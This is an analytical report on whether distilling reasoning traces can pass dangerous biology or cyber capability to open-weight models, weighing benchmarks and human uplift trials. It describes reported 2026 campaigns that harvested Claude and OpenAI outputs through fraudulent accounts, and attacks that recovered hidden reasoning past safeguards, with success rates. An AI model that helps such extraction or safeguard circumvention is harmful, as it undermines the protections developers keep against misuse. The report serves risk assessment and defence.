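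The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. It scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025, scored 3 to 5 points lower even with web browsing.

The model did best on written questions, and outscored the human experts on one set. It did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had given it extra training on this task because early experiments showed it was the model's weakest area compared with experts, but the model still did worse than they did.

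According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained versions did not reach the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had also placed o3 below that level.

O3 was not the most capable closed model at the time. As a precaution, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, so the gap between gpt-oss and the best closed models was probably wider than its gap with o3. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so the study underestimates how capable those models could become.

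Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, neither of which requires the model to store many new facts. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at each question did not help. Wallace and colleagues suggest that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world rather than on reasoning, so further pretraining might have achieved more than their method did.

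They also found a reason to doubt that more pretraining would bring quick gains. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but the model scored about the same on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that had not had this cut. This suggests that restoring the removed text might add little. Important facts probably appear many times in pretraining data, so a model can still learn them from half of it.

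### Restoring knowledge that developers left out

Removing nearly all of a subject from the training data has a much larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on general tests but much worse on questions about hazardous biology.

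The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text about it. After 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens, counting repeated text, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The 305 million tokens are the most that O'Brien and colleagues tried, though the figure is sometimes mistaken for the amount needed to restore the knowledge. The amount needed is unknown and could be much higher.

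This agrees with the earlier evidence that learning new facts takes more data than learning to use existing ones. However, the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size. A larger model with a better general grasp of biology might learn the missing facts faster.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the main test was easy to game, because always picking the longest of its four options would score 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Before the attempts to restore the knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

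A further experiment shows why these precautions were necessary. The team trained some models on deliberately false text about the subject, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The models can't have learned correct facts from false text, so they probably became better at guessing. A higher score after training on traces could have the same cause, and few studies of trace distillation check for it.

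Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well when supplied with a passage containing the answer. They point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much help the model gives. A written passage can't provide the hands-on experience that laboratory trials measure.

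### What can be said about the number of traces

None of these cybersecurity tests varied the number of traces, so they provide no learning curve or minimum. Cisco used two million examples to train Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, but that figure isn't a minimum, because the company was trying to build a good general assistant and didn't look for the smallest set that would work. A small set might still improve a suitable student's scores on security puzzles, which resemble programming problems. No published result shows whether a small set would help with long operations.

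In a January 2026 study, open-weight models trained on the outputs of safeguarded models were more capable at chemistry when they had more training data or a stronger teacher.

The gpt-oss study gives no information about trace numbers in hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance* allows a rough comparison by volume. Matching its 305 million tokens would take about 105,000 traces as long as s1's biology traces, and a thousand such traces would contain less than 1% of that text. The two kinds of text are not equivalent, because a trace might contain more relevant facts per token than a scientific paper, or repeat facts the student already knows. The comparison also applies only to a student whose developers removed the subject from its pretraining data. Most open-weight models have not been filtered that thoroughly, and the number of traces they need depends on how much they already know, which none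 of these studies measured.

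## Trace harvesting observed at AI companies

The companies that run the strongest teacher models have a different kind of evidence about trace numbers: the requests that reach their own servers. In 2026, several of them reported that other developers were collecting their models' outputs on a very large scale. Their figures measure how much was collected, and all come from one side of a dispute.

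### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the response) with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says all three sought Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out multi-step tasks.

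In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack", as Uren (2026) reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic published its figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026): over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also gave volumes for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (the developer of GLM) and Xiaomi.

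OpenAI described a much smaller campaign on September 30, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, all meant to extract reasoning that it hides from users. OpenAI gave no success rate. It also found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by July 28, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

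Google has reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming a culprit, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

The table compares these volumes with the 59,029 traces collected for s1 and the 804,745 examples DeepSeek-AI used to train its distilled models. All figures except those in the last two rows come from Anthropic.

| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges | Multiple of s1's harvest | Multiple of DeepSeek-AI's training set |
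|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 2,600 | 190 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 390 | 29 |
| MiniMax | To February 2026 | 13 million | 220 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 205 | 15 |
| Moonshot | To February 2026 | 3.4 million | 58 | 4 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 58 | 4 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
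| DeepSeek | To February 2026 | 150,000 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Not named (Google) | To February 2026 | 100,000 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Partly people linked to Moonshot (OpenAI) | July 24–25, 2026 | 16,000 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

At Alibaba's peak rate, collecting a thousand exchanges would take about half a minute, and a harvest the size of s1's would take less than half an hour.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. It compares this with an outside estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's whole fine-tuning set, and says the total is orders of magnitude larger even when divided among three companies. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as many tokens as R1's set, which is about one order of magnitude. But the actual split was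 far from equal. If each company's exchanges averaged the same number of tokens, MiniMax collected 19 to 51 times as many as R1's set contains, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came to 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's set.

### Why the volumes are not a minimum

The accused companies build general models, so they have little reason to stop collecting traces once they have enough for any one skill. The same is true of the teams behind the large public releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that keeps harvesting traces from each new teacher will collect a large number whether or not its student needs that many.

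Many of the exchanges also did not supply traces for training. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude partly to judge the quality of answers, and DeepSeek's earlier campaign included grading tasks and rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi models. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Part of the volume therefore reflects how many customers Moonshot had. Agentic work raises the count further, since a model may respond dozens of times during one task.

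Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the collected data they discarded. If all of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were traces, it would have kept about 390,000 by selecting as strictly as the s1 team, or about 15 million by keeping two-thirds, as the OpenThoughts team did with its early set.

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with less data than the campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It published no trace counts, student models or scores for either claim. The campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so "less data" gives little indication of how many exchanges are needed.

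The second claim is plausible if the student model already has the relevant knowledge, as LIMO's gains in science suggest, but much less plausible if the model lacks the facts it needs. Readers cannot tell which case Anthropic tested without the underlying results.

One of the campaigns aimed at cyber skill. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect cyber-related outputs from Claude Fable, gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results, and turned to other models, including another US company's. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges this took or how much Zhipu's model improved.

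Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This matters for trace counts because Qwen models are the most common students in research on trace distillation. If Anthropic is right, someone who fine-tunes one of these newer models on a thousand traces is adding to a much larger, earlier distillation. This does not affect the s1 and LIMO results, because their student, Qwen2.5, is older.

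### The dispute over attribution

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, linked Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's product plans.

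OpenAI more cautiously attributes a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI's November post also attributes some attempts to DeepSeek.

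The US government supports the companies' account. In July, it accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own records, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

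They also say that DeepSeek used the outputs of US models to train R1 and its base model, V3. DeepSeek-AI says that the web pages it used for pretraining already contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, and they differ mainly on whether DeepSeek collected the outputs on purpose.

In July, before the detailed accusations in September, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial was only about how it made Kimi K3, so it could be true even if the company had collected millions of exchanges. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's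 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Outsiders can't settle whether the accusations are true. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later allegation that rests on anonymous sources. It points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data. The accusers also compete with the accused, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it has long supported. Still, the accusations are detailed, and two rival companies have separately named both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Large-scale harvesting probably took place, even if some of the attributions and counts are wrong.

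### Whether the harvests worked

How much the student models gained is far less certain. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions against the companies but describe the size of the effect as "unclear and disputed". They say that another model's outputs can interact badly with the rest of a developer's training data, and that the resulting model doesn't always improve.

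CNAS argues that the campaigns must be worthwhile, because otherwise capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake. That argument is strongest if harvesting is expensive. Wildeford and Bearman think the expected cost was trivial compared with what the companies gained, and Anthropic says the resellers who supply access often use stolen cards and credentials. If harvesting is that cheap, even a small or doubtful gain would justify it.

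CNAS acknowledges that it can't measure the effect. A proper test would train the same model with and without the harvested data. That would require the developer's own model, its private training data and the harvested data, and for a leading model it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to US ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which would fit either their having copied the skills that are easiest to copy or their developers having put more work into skills that customers pay for.

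If the US accusation is correct, Kimi K3's developer had access to a very large number of Claude's outputs, but K3 still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in the government cyber tests in July. This suggests that a large general harvest doesn't automatically bring a student model up to the level of the best models in cybersecurity. However, the collected exchanges may have had little to do with security, and many of those in Anthropic's September count may have come too late to be used in training K3.

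### What size of harvest gets noticed

The harvests that companies have publicly described range from about 16,000 requests to 151 million exchanges. Anthropic also mentions a test run of just over 12,000 requests, most of which failed. The developer behind it followed with a larger campaign, which may be how Anthropic recognized the test. In OpenAI's case, the activity began at a low volume on July 1 and the large spikes came more than three weeks later, so OpenAI too may have identified the early requests only in hindsight.

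Even the 16,000 requests would have given the operators a thousand traces, as many as s1 was trained on, if one in sixteen had succeeded.

Newer safeguards should make this harder. In OpenAI's tests, automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, collecting a thousand hidden traces would take about 1,850 attempts on the older model and 500,000 on the newer one. Companies have noticed harvesting well within the range of 500,000 attempts. These rates are OpenAI's own averages, and a determined attacker would use whichever method worked best, so might need fewer attempts.

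According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says that early evidence shows a 90% to 99% drop in the data distillers collect, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. That is quick enough to stop a harvest of millions of exchanges, but not necessarily one of a thousand. Even the slowest campaign for which Anthropic gives both a volume and a duration, Xiaomi's, averaged about 1,700 exchanges every two hours.

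Harvests of a few thousand traces could be common without appearing in any of these reports. A small harvest is harder to tell apart from ordinary use, and a company that catches one has little reason to publish it. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, far more than the public cases cover.

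An invented example shows how much selective detection and publication can distort the public's view of harvest sizes. Suppose that 200 groups each collect 2,000 traces and five companies each collect 10 million exchanges. If the teacher's developer detects all five companies but only 5% of the small groups, and publishes only cases above 100,000 exchanges, the public will hear only about the five large harvests, even though 200 of the 205 were small. The developer itself will know of only ten of the small ones.

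Some harvesting involves no requests by the student's developer. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. Each provider also sees only the traffic on its own systems, which excludes open-weight teachers that people run privately. If any harvest has given a student a dangerous skill, the smallest one to do so may therefore be missing from these companies' counts.

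## From benchmark scores to real-world uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources at hand, usually the internet. A student model that scores ten points higher on a science test provides uplift only if someone uses it to do something they could not have done without it.

For a higher score to produce uplift in biology, several things have to be true:

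1. The model has improved in the subject that matters, and not only in the subjects that fill most of the test.
2. It can turn its knowledge into practical advice, such as explaining why an experiment failed.
3. An untrained user can get that advice out of it and notice when it is wrong.
4. The user can carry out the advice by hand.
5. The user does better than they would have done with the internet alone.

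Multiple-choice tests measure what the model knows, and troubleshooting tests measure the quality of its advice. Trials in which novices answer questions at a computer show whether people can get good advice from a model, but only laboratory trials show whether they can act on it. Neither kind of trial can measure uplift without a control group that works without the model. In cybersecurity, a model can run commands itself, so the simulated network attacks come closer to measuring real capability than any written biology test.

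An attack also takes more than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### How much biology there is in GPQA Diamond

Studies of trace distillation usually report GPQA Diamond as their science score. Of its 198 questions, 93 are chemistry, 86 are physics and only 19 are biology. A ten-point rise means about 20 more correct answers, and about two of those would be in biology if the gain were spread evenly across the questions. s1 answered 15 more questions correctly, which on the same assumption would include one or two in biology.

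The gain doesn't have to be the same in every subject. A student that improved by 11 points in chemistry and physics and not at all in biology would also score ten points higher overall.

Even a measured biology score would be very uncertain. Let g be the share of questions that the student gets right only after training, l the share that it got right only before, and N the number of questions. The standard error of the gain is then

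$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(g + l) - (g - l)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose that in every subject, training turns 20% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, for a gain of ten points. The last column shows the 95% range around that gain.

| Subject | Questions | Share of test | Range for a measured gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 93 | 47% | −1 to +21 |
| Physics | 86 | 43% | −1 to +21 |
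| Biology | 19 | 10% | −14 to +34 |
| All | 198 | 100% | +3 to +17 |

The overall gain is clearly real, but the biology result is consistent with anything from a substantial loss to a very large improvement. It would take about 110 biology questions to distinguish a ten-point gain from no gain.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts scored only 34% on the 448-question GPQA set from which Diamond is drawn, despite spending over half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. Experts in the relevant fields scored 65%. A high score is therefore relevant to uplift, because the model can answer questions that people can't easily look up. But the questions are academic, and few resemble the problems that stop an experiment from working.

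### WMDP and the meaning of a high score

The most widely used public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version in use now is somewhat smaller, with about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry (*Distinguishable Deletion*, 2026). Small sample size is therefore not a problem, as it is with GPQA.

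WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. They don't test the dangerous information itself, because publishing such a test would help attackers, and the team removed anything sensitive. WMDP is thus a proxy in two respects, since it measures knowledge instead of ability and that knowledge is only related to the hazardous kind.

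Li and colleagues conclude from this that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. In a distillation study, a WMDP score that stays near the 25% expected from guessing is therefore fairly good evidence of safety, while a rise is weak evidence of danger. The format weakens that evidence further, because WMDP includes the easily gamed biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues had to trim.

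### Troubleshooting tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with academic partners, is harder to pass by guessing. Virologists wrote its questions about practical laboratory problems, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone marking statements at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of answering a four-statement question correctly, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements.

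Experts do poorly on the test, and the best models now score more than twice as high. The table combines figures from two sources. Anthropic used the test with images in June 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection AI's first open-weight model, used the 107 text-only questions of a later release in November.

| Version of the test | Model or group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With images | Expert virologists | 22.1% |
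| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 57% |
| Text only | Expert virologists | 21.1% |
| | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 50.5% |
| | Beam (open-weight) | 52% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52% |
| | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 56.4% |

The two versions have different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, several models that anyone can download clearly beat the experts, so someone who wanted a teacher with this kind of knowledge would not need a closed model. But these models are huge. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so its score is weak evidence about what a student with 7 or 32 billion parameters could retain.

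VCT scores may also no longer track the differences that matter. Mythos 5 scored one point lower than Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic found significant gains over Preview across its chemical and biological evaluations as a whole. Opus 4.8 also scored three points lower than Opus 4.7.

LAB-Bench covers a wider range of ordinary research work: finding papers, reading figures, using databases, handling DNA sequences and spotting errors in laboratory procedures. It is also mostly a test of advice, and the original version was multiple-choice. Models have come close to perfect scores on parts of it and have passed the human level on its cloning questions.

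*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test with more than 1,900 tasks in more realistic form. For example, where the old test showed the model a figure, the new one may require it to find the paper and the figure, then write its own answer. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The skills tested were much the same, so much of the earlier scores had depended on the convenient form of the questions. Medical exam gains from trace distillation come from questions in the same convenient form. Even the new version leaves out laboratory work, unclear goals and projects that last for weeks.

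### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. The novices could use either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading models of mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
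|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The Human Pathogen test has the same format as VCT. Across all tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

This is strong evidence that untrained people can get expert-level answers out of a model. But the group was small (ten people without a science background did all the written tests), and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

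The novices using models also scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the models 49.2%, and on LAB-Bench they scored 42.2% and 60.5%. Even when these novices said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right less than half the time. A user who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one, and in a laboratory that mistake can waste days of work.

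The exception was a long virology task on which novices with models did slightly worse than those without, 53.4% to 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the models with less to add, which fits the idea that models help novices partly by finding the right source.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether such answers help people do physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with no human guidance beyond safety training and a short course on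 using language models.

Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
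|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The result for growing cells was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no effect and even some harm, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

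Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, mostly by small margins. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. People who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Reading the null result

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the result with an earlier finding that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, among other models. With much the same models, novices working at a computer raised their VCT scores fivefold, but novices in a laboratory completed the core sequence no more often than the control group.

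The natural explanation is that test scores overstate uplift because they don't measure manual skill or the ability to judge things by sight. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from video than from text, which would explain the popularity of YouTube. Benchmark questions are also written by experts, who know what to ask and which details matter, while a novice may not know enough to ask the same questions.

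Anthropic likewise says that its own models' real-world performance tends to lag behind their test scores in many fields, and that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes expertise in both the science and the use of models.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above what they saw. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17.5%.

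The models are also out of date. Wrong DNA sequences were a major obstacle in 2025, and Laurent and colleagues found that tools such as code execution substantially improve newer models' work on this kind of task. People may also get better at using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The best evidence that stronger models give more help is Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, which uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, though it admits that certainty is difficult. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and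 obvious judgment than with previous models".

Its strongest evidence came from an exercise in defending crops against a hypothetical plant disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with a language-model expert and Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams, and graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days.

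Six teams are too few to show that specialists no longer have an advantage. No team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift directly, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In a separate trial with five teams planning harmful scenarios, every plan had critical gaps. The assessment mainly concerns people with scientific training, who may well gain a great deal from a model even if novices at the bench gain little.

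In September, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and notes that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May. The decision therefore rests largely on exercises with small numbers of people.

The only later novice trial with published results was small and involved no laboratory work. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. An expert scored 17 of the 20 plans at zero, so the median was zero in both groups. The mean was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant who scored 56 accounts for most of that difference.

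Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because every participant had a model and so there was no internet-only group for comparison. It does show that most untrained participants failed even at planning, despite using models that beat virologists on VCT. But an average can hide the few people who matter most for misuse, such as the participant who scored 56.

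On balance, high scores on written tests are poor evidence that a novice can do the work. The laboratory trial is also weak evidence that today's best models give little help, but it may be more relevant to distilled students than its age suggests. OpenAI's specially trained gpt-oss scored about as well on biology tests as o3, so the participants in 2025 already had models at roughly the level of a strong open-weight model of that year. A small student distilled from a much better teacher could surpass that level only if it retained the teacher's knowledge, which a few traces seem least able to transfer. Much of the newer models' advantage also depends on using tools, which the small distilled students of 2025 could hardly do.

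### What a trial of a distilled student would have to measure

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people used a model distilled from reasoning traces for laboratory work. Such a trial would need four groups, all with internet access: one with no model, one with the student model before distillation, one with the distilled student and one with the teacher. Without the second group, any benefit from the distilled student over the internet alone might come from abilities it had before distillation.

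Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of people succeed at a harmless task with the internet alone, 59% with the original student, 60% with the distilled student and 69% with the teacher. The distilled student gives five points of uplift over the internet alone, but training on the traces added only one of those points, and most of the teacher's uplift did not carry over. The two students would also have to be equally willing to answer, or the trial would partly measure refusals.

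Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. Detecting a difference like the one that Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells, 55.3% against 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group, or 800 in all. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% who completed the core sequence would take nearly 320 per group. Recording progress step by step would get more information from each participant, and a trial should plan for that from the start.

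Before the laboratory trial, the researchers should test which relevant facts the original student model lacks and whether the distilled one has gained them. They could do this for models trained on different numbers of traces, and then give participants only the versions that differ clearly. During the trial, they should record how often the model gives wrong advice and how often participants follow it. A small model that has learned to reason fluently but lacks most of the relevant facts could be worse for novices than no model, because they are unlikely to notice its mistakes.
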